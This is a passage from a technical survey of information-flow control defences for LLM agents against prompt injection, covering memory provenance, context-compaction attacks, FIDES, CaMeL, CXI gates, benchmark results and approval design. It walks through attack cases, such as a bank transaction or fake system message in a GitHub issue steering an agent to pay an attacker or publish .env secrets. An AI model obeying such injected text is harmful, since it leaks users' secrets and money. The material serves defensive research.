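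Labels are harder to keep when an agent stores its own summary of what it has read. A digital signature on the summary would identify only the agent, so *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also records which earlier memory entries influenced each new one and scores each influence. A new entry inherits the untrusted label if any untrusted entry influenced it with a score above a threshold.

The threshold is hard to set. Ouyang and Hou simulated scores that started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewrite, so the fifth rewrite scored 0.22. A test with one rewrite suggested that any threshold up to 0.30 was safe, but five rewrites needed a threshold of 0.10 or less. Lower thresholds also pass the label to more memories that are harmless, and at zero every memory inherits the labels of everything the agent had retrieved. In a version of AgentDojo that Ouyang and Hou deliberately made easy to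 attack, MemLineage cut successful attacks from six out of six to none, but six cases are too few to show how it would perform in general.

*PerMIT* treats everything from outside as untrusted, however often a model has rewritten it, until a user or a checking model confirms the exact value for use with a particular tool. This avoids having to estimate influence. *PerMIT* proves that if two runs display the same things at these confirmations, the agent behaves the same way in both, whatever else its untrusted memory contains. This is noninterference with an exception for what the confirmations display. The exception is broader than it may appear, because a confirmation doesn't cover the purpose or the other arguments of a call. For example, an account confirmed for one payment remains approved for a later payment of a different amount.

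### When a summary replaces the conversation

Long conversations lose their labels even within a session. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. The software inserted every summary as if the user had written it.

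This undermines defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested one called Progent, configured to write a new list of permitted actions for each request. In one case, a user asks about last month's spending, and the agent reads a bank transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits the payment.

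The attack also works when the attacker's text contains no instruction. A user gives an account for the rent, and the attacker's notice states a different one as plain information. With summaries from a leading model, the new permissions allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. The permissions never allowed this when Progent worked from the user's own words. When the summarising model was told to leave out account numbers and similar details, the permissions still allowed a payment to the attacker in 41% of banking cases.

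Fei and colleagues prove that no improvement in the summary can fully solve this. Let p_L be the chance that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side measures how different legitimate and forged records look, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If it is 0.1, a system that accepts 90% of legitimate records must also accept at least 80% of forged ones. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's argument about identical documents covers the case where it is 0.

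In a system like FIDES, the summary would take the label of everything the model read to write it, so the restrictions would survive compaction, but the distinction between the user's words and everyone else's would be lost. Fei and colleagues preserve that distinction by giving the agent the summary and giving Progent only exact copies of the user's messages. A cryptographic tag added when each message arrives shows that nobody has altered it, and further checks catch messages that are missing or out of order. If any check fails, Progent permits no actions. In 40 AgentDojo runs that included attacks, no attacker's action succeeded.

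This protects an account number the user typed. If the user instead asks the agent to pay the account in the landlord's letter, the tags show that the user made the request but not that the landlord wrote the letter. Fei and colleagues prove that their limit still applies to the number in the letter, so the company must authenticate the letter's source.

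## Keeping the agent useful while blocking unsafe actions

Strict label tracking can disable an agent as soon as it opens its first email, because the same model reads text from outsiders and decides what to do next. Most remedies separate these two jobs, so that the model that decides, called the planner, sees as little of that text as possible.

### Passing references instead of text

A planner can often move data without reading it. If a user asks an agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the request already settles which tools to use and who receives the message. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, takes advantage of this in four steps:

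1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label on each part with the label on the planner's context.
2. If a part would make the context's label more restrictive, the software stores it and shows the planner only a name for it, such as "#email_1".
3. The planner writes a tool call with that name in place of the text.
4. Just before the call runs, the software replaces the name with the stored text and checks all the labels.

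The context keeps its label because the planner has read only a name. Different parts of the call can now have different labels. The tool choice and recipient are trusted because they come from the user's request, while the message body has the emails' untrusted label. A policy can require a trusted tool choice and recipient but accept an untrusted body.

### Letting a second model read the text

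References alone don't help when the task depends on understanding the text. In those cases, FIDES uses a second, quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. The planner sends the second model a question and the names of some stored texts, and gets back the name of a stored answer.

Costa and colleagues compare three planners on the task of summarising the top three emails and sending the summary to someone on Slack. Their policy bars a planner from sending the message once it has read untrusted text.

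| Planner | What it does | Has it read the emails? | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reads the emails, writes a summary and sends it | Yes | Refused |
| Reference-passing | Gets a name for the emails, opens them to write a summary and sends it | Yes | Refused |
| Reference-passing with a quarantined model | Gets a name for the emails, asks the second model for a summary, gets a name for that and sends it | No | Allowed |

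If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker, the first two planners read that instruction while they have a messaging tool, so only the policy protects the user. In the third design, the quarantined model reads the instruction but can't send anything, and the instruction never reaches the planner.

The attacker can still change the summary. An email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues note, or report that a late project is on schedule. The colleague then receives false information in a message from the user. Requiring a trusted message body would prevent this, but it would also block every summary of an outsider's email.

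Under the intersection rule, the order of steps matters less when the agent uses a quarantined model. The finance assistant in the earlier example lost the right to pay the electricity bill once it had read the intern's page. If a quarantined model corrects the spelling on that page instead, the intern's text never enters the planner's context, and the assistant can pay the bill before or after the correction. An account number taken from the page would still be labeled as the intern's, so a payment to that account would fail the check.

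### Limiting the answer to a type

In some tasks, the planner has to learn something from the text before it can choose the next step. For example, a user may ask an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. FIDES can handle this as follows:

1. The planner fetches the emails and gets a name for them.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no.
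3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, and gets a name for these details.
5. It passes that name to the calendar tool.

In step 2, the software uses constrained decoding, which limits the quarantined model to tokens that fit the type, so even a hijacked model can only answer yes or no. FIDES adds the type to the answer's label, so a policy can allow a yes or no from an untrusted email while blocking free text from it.

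If a type has n possible values, an answer of that type carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

| Permitted answer | Possible values | Maximum influence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 20 issue labels | 20 | 4.3 bits |
| One of 3,000 approved suppliers | 3,000 | 11.6 bits |
| An amount from $0.01 to $5,000 | 500,000 | 18.9 bits |
| Free text | No fixed number | No fixed limit |

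These limits apply to each answer separately, so if the planner asks ten yes-or-no questions about one email, the email's author can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers.

An answer of only a few bits can also cause a lot of harm. If the planner asks whether an invoice matches its order, a false yes can release the whole payment. A company should judge a typed answer by the worst action that any permitted value could trigger. The supplier still influences the payment through that one bit, so the plain intersection rule would refuse the payment. Accepting the answer is an endorsement, even if a policy accepts it automatically.

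Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version of FIDES they tested, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. Their results therefore don't show how well typed answers work in practice.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by fixing the whole plan in advance. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model translates the user's request into a program. Ordinary software then runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from what the tools return. The first model never receives those values. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the software checks these records against rules for each tool.

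The program would fetch the three emails, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the summary. FIDES takes the same steps, but its planner chooses each one after the previous step has finished. The planner can also open a stored text if it has to, but it then loses permissions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's planner does not have this option.

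A fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding steps, but it doesn't prevent a bad value from entering a planned step, which is how an attacker got access to the front door in the earlier test of CaMeL. Girrens and Wang tested SPA, which also fixes the plan first, with and without label checks. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and 949 attacks from AgentDojo. Four attacks succeeded without the checks. Adding the checks stopped those four, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 29%. About half of all runs ended before any tool ran, typically because the plan would have passed an untrusted result to an action that required trusted data.

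When SPA rejects a plan, the planner doesn't get a second attempt. Otherwise, it could keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed.

Whoever writes the tool descriptions can also influence a fixed plan, because the planner reads the descriptions before it makes the plan. SPA has an optional mode that hides them from the planner. In this mode, a model describes the tools that the request seems to need, and the software looks for installed tools that match. This matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and the agent completed only 14% of tasks even without label checks.

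### Warning the user about untrusted data

Prompt Flow Integrity (Kim et al., 2025) asks the user instead of refusing. A trusted agent has the user's full access and handles references to untrusted data, while an untrusted agent with a restricted token reads the data itself. Unlike a quarantined model, the untrusted agent can have tools, such as web search, as long as they expose nothing private.

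The software alerts the user in three situations:

- The trusted agent is about to put untrusted data into a tool call that the untrusted agent could not make itself.
- The trusted agent wants to follow instructions found in untrusted data, such as an installation guide.
- The final answer contains untrusted data.

The alert shows the data, where it came from and what the agent is about to do with it. The agent continues only if the user approves.

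The first alert comes close to detecting privilege amplification because it compares an action with the access of the agent that read the text. But like a two-level label, it groups all outside authors together under one restricted token, unless someone marks particular sources as trusted.

The third alert covers a gap in FIDES, which doesn't normally check its answers to the user. If Copilot had worked this way, Bob would have seen that his sales figures came from Eve's report, whatever she told the model in her hidden sentence. But if the company treated every colleague's file as untrusted, almost every answer would trigger an alert.

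### AgentDojo and the results from 2025

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, which simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or finding a hotel. To test security, it pairs a user task with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's text in data that the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Resisting these benchmark attacks is weaker evidence that a defence is secure than resisting attacks written specifically against it.

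Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with an attack that tells the agent which tools to call. With suitable policies on, no attack achieved a goal that the policies forbid. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against a basic agent. Using references to stored texts was not enough on its own, because the planner could still open the texts and act on them.

The table shows how many tasks each planner completed with GPT-4o when the policies were on and there were no attacks.

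| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| Reference-passing | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% | 46% |
| FIDES | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

FIDES beat the basic planner by 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 points with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allow many tools after the agent reads untrusted data, so hiding text helped little.

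References and quarantined models also make an agent harder for its model to operate. With the policies off, FIDES's task completion rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than the basic planner's with o1, but 23.7 points lower with GPT-4o. GPT-4o sometimes confused the names of stored texts or made unnecessary calls. Much of the drop in completed tasks therefore came from the model's mistakes, which a better model can reduce.

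Kim and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it and resisted the attacks. Across four models from 2024, this "secure utility rate" rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% with Prompt Flow Integrity. These figures aren't comparable with those for FIDES, because Kim and colleagues changed some tasks and added data-injection attacks. They also counted an attack as failed whenever the user received an alert, which assumes users read alerts and refuse the right ones.

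With GPT-4o, the system raised 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every tool call. The system took 63% longer than the ordinary agent and used 91% more tokens. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and their system did not. In 76% of these, the model used a reference incorrectly or asked the untrusted agent a poor question.

### Results from 2026

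Kolluri and colleagues, including several of FIDES's designers, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent working alone against an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore count how many tasks each agent finishes without any approvals.

Their own system, Prudentia, adds planning advice to FIDES. The planner can see the labels and the policy for each tool. Before it opens a stored text, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without human help.

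| Model | Asks before every consequential action | Basic planner with label checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed more than twice as many tasks without human approval as an agent that asks for approval each time. When people could approve any number of actions, Prudentia completed 80.0% of tasks, compared with 72.3% for the other agent. Flow control can therefore save work as well as add protection for a company that already requires approvals. But this requires a capable model, since GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES alone.

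The extra steps also cost money. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost 0.4 cents for the basic planner with label checks, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many user tasks as the ordinary agent, because the planted instructions no longer distracted the planner. WASP suits this design unusually well because its two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the planner to read what other people wrote.

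### Tasks with no safe plan

Whether a planner can avoid reading untrusted text depends on the task. Let D be the set of possible contents of the agent's data, and S(d) the action sequences that would complete the task if the data were d. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if at least one sequence works in every case:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

A task is data-independent if a planner can choose the sequence of actions without looking at the data. Forwarding or summarising three emails is data-independent, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. "Do everything on my to-do list" is data-dependent, because the right actions depend on the list. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as data-dependent.

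If strangers can write the to-do list, an agent can't follow it without letting them influence what it does. A company has to make an exception, such as letting the quarantined model choose from a short list of permitted actions, or asking a person. Some of these tasks become safe without an exception if the labels identify the writers. For example, if only engineers can edit the list and they are allowed to do everything on it themselves, following it doesn't amplify anyone's access.

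Labels can also make a data-dependent task look safer than it is. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the amounts and dates, which the test labeled as trusted. GPT-4o flagged one large amount as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, but the sender of a transfer chooses its amount, so an outsider could trigger a password change by sending a large one.

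### Enforcing policies in typed programs

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that lets an agent keep planning after it has read untrusted text, but with fewer rights. The agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, a programming language whose types can describe what code may do as well as what data it handles. The system checks the types before the program runs and returns any error to the model so it can try again.

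One example is an agent that writes bibliographies using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a type called "Trusted", and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create a value of that type. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only Trusted values. The agent can sort and filter entries freely, but a program that writes an invented entry fails the type check. In a test on 100 topics, ELBA produced no citations with incorrect details out of 925, against 19 out of 1,002 for an ordinary agent. The types don't ensure that the papers are relevant.

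ELBA controls information flow with an existing Haskell library that tracks labels while the program runs. The program can start a subagent to read an untrusted message. The subagent may still use tools, but its rights drop to those of the message's source. This resembles the intersection rule, and it lets the subagent do some data-dependent work that a quarantined model without tools can't do. The main agent keeps its own rights as long as it handles the subagent's answer by reference.

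Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| | ELBA | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without policies | 14–18 of 21 | 13–17 of 21 |
| Tasks completed with policies | 8–10 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |
| Tasks completed with policies, under attack | 40–52 of 105 | 22–30 of 105 |

With only 21 tasks, some of the differences in the second row could be due to chance, but the larger tests under attack show the same pattern. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

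The models resisted every attack in these tests even without policies, so the benchmark could not measure how much protection the policies added. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a successful injection by making ELBA's subagents carry out the attacker's instructions. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. However, the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% without policies to 40–48% with them.

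### Checking each call before it runs

Instead of constraining how the agent plans, a company can check each proposed action just before it takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a gate called CXI that makes three separate checks:

1. **Fields.** Something with the right authority must have chosen each important value in the call. A test log may supply the path of the file that failed, for example, but it may not supply the approval status.
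2. **Effect.** If the call contains something that another program will interpret, such as a code change or a database command, trusted software must have authorised its exact effect. For a code change, the authorization covers one version of the project and one set of edits.
3. **Invocation.** The call itself must have a permission that the gate uses up when it runs. Otherwise, text in a log could make the agent repeat a permitted action.

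All three authorizations apply to one exact action, so any later edit to the call invalidates them.

Untrusted text can fill an important field only through what Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release, in which trusted code checks the value and approves it for one field. A file path from a log might pass this check for the "file path" field, but the agent couldn't reuse it to choose a command. This is stricter than accepting any value of a given type, because the approval also specifies where the value may go.

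Checking only the format of a call lets unsafe actions through, because an attacker's "approved" has the same format as a manager's. In 192 test cases, a format check let an unauthorised action through every time, while CXI blocked every unauthorised action and still allowed the legitimate ones.

In 400 runs with coding agents, CXI let no unauthorised field, effect or call through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. In 73 of the other runs, the software could not parse the model's output. In 61, the proposed change had no authorisation, and in 35 the change ran but did not complete the task.

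The gate depends on knowing what influenced each field. When a company runs its own model, CXI can generate each important field from a prompt that contains only permitted inputs. With a commercial service, CXI can control what it sends to the model but can't inspect how the service processes that input. The policies also take work. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields for 24 tools, and the first audit found 18 faults, including a rule that accepted approval in ordinary prose.

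A type check can reject a whole program before any of it runs, whereas a gate may refuse a call after the agent has already completed earlier steps. But type checking requires developers to build the agent in a suitable language, while a gate can work with many kinds of planner. For the supplier that falsely raised its bill from $1,200 to $4,800, a payment gate could accept the invoice amount only if it matches the purchase order. It would take the account number from the company's supplier records, so the invoice could not redirect the money.

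## Deploying flow control and deciding what people must approve

In 2026 Microsoft and GitHub offered several components for flow control, so companies no longer have to build it from research papers. Most of the components were experimental, and a company could try them separately or together.

### What was available in 2026

The most complete component is a version of FIDES, a system designed by Costa and colleagues, in Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it on 20 May. Developers add it to an agent with one configuration object. The component has two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, and three confidentiality levels: public, private, and "user identity" for personal data and credentials. According to Microsoft's documentation from June, it works only in Python.

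FIDES was still changing in the autumn. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 1.26.0 of the Python toolkit, dated 13 November, with a new FIDES option that Microsoft labels experimental. The previous version, released days earlier, made FIDES refuse a call when the tool's policy is invalid, which suggests that some such calls could get through before. Version 1.26.0 closed gaps in replayed conversations by making FIDES treat replayed messages without a verified label cautiously and reject stored histories that are altered or incomplete. A company on an older version should upgrade before relying on the labels.

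GitHub's MCP server, the connector in the Pacman attack, can attach labels to its results if the user adds a header to its configuration. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the labelling code, separate software handles enforcement, so the labels have no effect if the agent ignores them. Version 1.0.5, from May, assigns labels as follows.

| Result | From a public repository | From a private repository |
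|---|---|---|
| File contents | Untrusted, public | Trusted, private |
| Issues | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |

Microsoft, however, says that the same feature treats issues from private repositories as trusted. Because the two accounts conflict, a company should check the labels its own server returns before writing a policy that depends on them.

For agents that can't read labels, GitHub (2025) offers a simpler control called Lockdown mode, which restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. Users can also choose which individual tools the server loads.

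Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, has an experimental flag, FIDES_IFC, that makes the agent keep a context label and apply built-in policies to selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft says the flag doesn't yet cover all of that server's tools or any other MCP server, so a developer who also connects a chat service gets no checks on chat messages. A separate control, Assisted Permissions, automatically reviews the agent's requests. GitHub was still changing it in late November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anyone who wants to use FIDES_IFC should first confirm that it still works in their version.

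The last component is an open-source gateway that adds labels and policies to MCP servers that have none. For each tool, somebody must describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests basing policies on the annotations many MCP tools already have. A tool that only reads from a closed system could always run, one that reads from the open internet could run only with public arguments, and a destructive one could require review. This saves a lot of work but relies on developers having annotated their tools correctly.

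### A hostile issue, step by step

Microsoft demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The agent can read issues, post comments, read files to quote source code, and write files to correct small mistakes. An attacker opens an issue about a failed build on macOS and adds a paragraph below the bug report that imitates a system message. In it, the attacker claims that a maintainer has approved access to the repository's secrets, and tells the agent to read .env, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and post its contents as a reply.

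The table assumes that the model believes every word.

| What the agent does | Label on the result | Context afterwards | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts work | None | Trusted, public | None |
| Reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed, because the developer listed this tool as safe in any context |
| Reads .env | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Tries to post the contents | None | Untrusted, private | Stopped, because the comment tool accepts only public contexts |
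| Tries to overwrite a build file instead | None | Untrusted, private | Stopped, because the writing tool refuses untrusted contexts |

The developer in this example chose to have FIDES send each violation to a person for approval. The last two calls therefore produce approval requests, and the secret stays private unless somebody approves the comment.

The announcement also says that FIDES blocks comments while any untrusted content is in the context, but the code doesn't set this rule. It restricts the comment tool only by confidentiality, so the tool should still run after the agent has read a hostile issue, as long as the agent hasn't read anything private. If the issue tells the agent to reply that anyone with this bug should install a certain package, the comment would be posted because the context is untrusted but public. This is privilege amplification because the attacker could have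 posted the same advice, but not from the project's own account.

The documentation is unclear about whether FIDES stops tools that lack an integrity setting when the context is untrusted. One setting lists tools "allowed to run even when the context is untrusted", which implies that FIDES stops all others. But the file-reading tool isn't on that list, and in the walk-through it runs after the agent reads the hostile issue. The file-reading and comment tools both lack an integrity setting, so a default that stopped one should stop the other. Developers should set the rule explicitly for every tool that matters.

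If they do this for the comment tool, every reply will need approval, because the agent always reads an issue before replying to it. The project could instead let the agent choose from a few fixed replies, such as a request for the version number, and require approval for anything else.

The example's file-reading tool also marks every file as private, so the agent needs approval to quote even public source code in a comment. FIDES accepts a separate label for each item a tool returns, so a developer could mark source files as public and credentials as private.

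By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and uses a quarantined model to read it. Microsoft turned this off to show that the checks work even when the main model reads the attack. When hiding is on, the main model never sees the false system message, but each issue requires an extra model call and the agent works from summaries. The quarantined model also answers only one question at a time, so it can't hold a longer exchange about a complicated report.

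### The order of work

A company that turns on blocking first will stop a lot of legitimate work, and its staff will probably turn the checks off again. A safer order has five steps:

1. **Label the sources.** Begin with sources that outsiders can write to, such as tickets, incoming email and web pages. Where a tool returns a mixture, label each item separately. If everything it returns comes from the same kind of author, one label on the tool is enough.
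2. **Name the consequential actions.** These include payments, merges, messages and deletions. They also include edits to shared pages that other agents read.
3. **Write the policies.** For each action, decide whether untrusted text may influence it and how confidential the context may be. Then decide whether a violation should block the call or ask a person. A run that starts at night has nobody to ask, so blocking is usually the better choice there.
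4. **Log without blocking.** FIDES can carry labels through a run without enforcing any policy. Microsoft recommends this for existing agents, so that developers can see in the log what FIDES would have blocked.
5. **Enforce.** Start with actions that the company can't undo and that the log shows would rarely cause a false refusal, then extend the checks to others.

An attack can succeed during the dry run in the fourth step, so developers should keep any existing approval requirements on. Microsoft's table of settings describes the log as a record of blocked calls and calls held for approval. A dry run neither blocks calls nor holds them, so developers should trigger a harmless violation to confirm that it appears in the log.

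The log is most useful when developers group its entries by source and tool. Suppose a support agent makes 2,000 calls in two weeks and 700 of them break a policy. If 450 of those come after the agent reads the company's own list of opening hours, which nobody had labelled, one new label removes all 450 violations. If another 200 are refunds that follow a customer's ticket, no label will help, because the customer's text does influence them, so the company needs an exception for those refunds. The remaining 50 are few enough for somebody to read.

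### How labelling fails

The simplest failure is a missing label. According to the announcement, FIDES treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so text from an unlabelled web search could cause a payment. The documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public, but also a rule that an unlabelled tool takes the combined label of its inputs. Under that rule, a page fetched from an address the user typed would count as trusted. Developers can avoid the uncertainty by labelling every tool.

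Both versions of the default are unsafe for secrets. If a tool that reads payroll records has no label, its results count as public and any comment tool is allowed to publish them. Developers can change the default to private, so that unlabelled tools block public messages until somebody labels them. This makes a missing label easy to notice, whereas under the original default developers might not notice it until the data has leaked.

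Over-tainting is easier to see. Once an agent reads one untrusted issue, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless a developer removes the issue from the context. In the log, refusals become more common as runs get longer, and many involve actions unrelated to the issue. Microsoft is considering labels for individual messages. For now, developers can start a new run for each issue or leave hiding on, since hidden text taints the context only if the agent opens it.

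Flow control does not detect amplification among colleagues when it treats them all as equally trusted. GitHub's server labels files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them, but a private repository may have hundreds of collaborators with very different rights. Suppose that 200 employees can edit a repository of operating instructions, and that an agent reads those instructions before it restarts production servers. If only five of those employees are allowed to restart the servers, any of the other 195 can still cause a restart by editing a file. Because the edited file is still labeled as trusted, every check passes and the log shows no violations.

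A company can find these cases by applying the intersection rule to everyone who can write to a source. If W(s) is that set of people for source s, and P(u, a) again means that u may perform action a, then:

s is trusted for action a ⇔ P(u, a) is true for every u in W(s)

The company may trust the instructions for editing documentation but not for restarting servers. FIDES in Agent Framework gives each item only one integrity label, so it can't express this difference. The company can label the repository as untrusted for any agent that restarts servers, or move the restart instructions to a repository that only the five can edit. Labels that name the writers, as in Conflux, would work for both actions, and the company wouldn't have to move any files.

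### Endorsement and declassification

Some work can't proceed unless somebody relaxes a label. Endorsement relaxes an integrity label, as when the finance director calls a supplier to confirm its bank details. Declassification relaxes a confidentiality label by releasing data to people who couldn't read it before, as when a sales director publishes last quarter's figures.

Declassification is dangerous when an attacker can trigger it, as happened when the hostile issue led the agent to post the contents of a private file. Robust declassification therefore requires that untrusted data not influence the decision to release information.

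Microsoft gives an example policy for an agent that sends messages to channels in Teams, its workplace chat service. The policy looks up the channel's members, M, and compares them with the permitted readers of the message, R. It tries these rules in order:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the message.
2. If M ⊆ R, so that every member may already read the content, allow the message.
3. Otherwise, ask a person, and list the members who would gain access.

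In Microsoft's sample call, the context is untrusted, and the message announces that a new model will launch on Friday. Only two people are allowed to read it. If the channel has five members, including those two, the policy triggers a prompt for approval to reveal the news to the other three. If the channel contains only those two, the message is sent without a prompt.

Microsoft says that this policy allows declassification only in trusted contexts and that a prompt injection can't trigger it. But the code also lets a person approve the release in an untrusted context, so an attacker can trigger the approval request and rely on somebody clicking "yes". A company that wants the full guarantee should change the third rule to refuse the release and have the user start it from a fresh run.

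Under the first rule, data can also leak without an attacker. In a trusted context, the policy doesn't compare the members with the permitted readers. If a manager asks an agent to tell the team about a launch and the model adds a confidential sales figure by mistake, the policy allows the message. For very sensitive data, the policy should compare the two lists in every context.

The policy should treat an empty member list as an error. If a failed lookup returned an empty list, nobody would be missing from R, and the second rule would allow the message.

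### Who may approve, for what and for how long

An endorsement can amplify privilege if the wrong person gives it. If an engineer could endorse an account number for a payment, the engineer could influence payments without permission to make them. Only people who are allowed to perform an action should therefore be able to endorse data for it. They also need a way to check the data that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a telephone call or a purchase order. Bob had the authority to close a sales region, but he would have needed a source other than Copilot's summary to check Eve's figures before endorsing them.

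The person who approves declassification should have the authority to decide who reads the data. Often, fewer people have that authority than can read the data. In Microsoft's email example, Alex is allowed to read Priya's preview of the quarterly sales, but that doesn't mean he is allowed to pass it to Marco. Asking Alex for approval can prevent an accidental leak but not a deliberate one, because he could forward the email himself.

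Like an authorization in CXI, the approval should cover one exact call and lapse if anything in it changes. This is hard to build correctly. According to Releasebot, version 1.26.0 of Agent Framework tightened the link between an approval and the stored call it refers to. Copilot CLI had a similar problem, for which Releasebot records a fix on 26 November. When an MCP server had the same name as one of Copilot's own permission types, approving that server's tools for a session also approved Copilot's built-in requests, which could include shell commands.

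Asking about every call is excessive when the same safe decision keeps coming up, so some endorsements should last beyond a single call. How long they last should depend on what could change and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Decision | Who may give it | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a supplier's new account number | Someone who may make payments | Payments to that supplier, up to the value of its orders | When the number changes, or after a year |
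| Let an agent follow a bug report | Someone who may merge the code | One proposed change | When anyone edits the change |
| Post private text in public | The owner of the text | One message to one place | When the message has gone |
| Let an agent label issues | A maintainer | A fixed list of labels | When the list changes |

The periods are suggestions. The first and last rows are standing rules, and a company should store them where no agent can edit them. Each rule should have a named owner, or it will stay in force long after it is needed.

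### What an approval prompt must show

An approval is useful only if the person can tell a normal request from an attack. FIDES currently shows the tool's name and the label that caused the violation. For the hostile issue, a maintainer would learn that the agent is trying to post a comment and that the context is private. A maintainer who expects the agent to comment on issues could easily approve that. A better prompt would include the following:

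| What to show | In the case of the hostile issue |
|---|---|
| The exact action | The full text of the comment, and the issue it would appear on |
| Where confidential data came from | The file .env |
| Who would gain access | Anyone on the internet |
| Whose text the agent had read | The author of the issue, who has no role in the project |
| Whether the action can be undone | No, because people may copy the text before anyone deletes it |

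The software should take these details from its own records. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker who steers the model can shape what the approver reads. According to Releasebot, Copilot CLI's approval prompts in some connected editors showed a description of a shell command instead of the command itself until a fix on 25 November 2026. A misleading description could have led people to approve a harmful command.

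People also need details they can understand. The Teams policy lists new readers by user ID, which is a long string of letters and digits. Few people would recognise a colleague, or notice an outsider, from one. Names and job titles would help, along with a count if the list is long.

Refusing should be as easy as approving, and the agent should accept a refusal. An agent that asks again after each refusal gives the attacker several chances and wears the approver down. Microsoft has changed its .NET code samples to instruct the model not to retry a refused call (Releasebot lists the change in early November). This instruction only discourages retries, but software outside the model could enforce the refusal by rejecting identical calls for the rest of the run.

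### How many prompts people can handle

Microsoft argues that asking a person to approve every consequential action scales poorly and "erodes vigilance", but it gives no measurements. Invariant Labs observed that many Claude Desktop users choose "Always Allow", which also suggests that frequent requests make people less careful. Neither source shows how often a tired approver accepts an attack. That rate probably depends on the prompt and the person, and it is much harder to estimate than the number of approval prompts.

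Suppose that a team's agents take 200 actions a day and ask for approval whenever the context contains low-trust text. In the earlier calculation, this was true of 64% of contexts after 20 reads. The team would receive:

200 × 0.64 = 128 prompts a day

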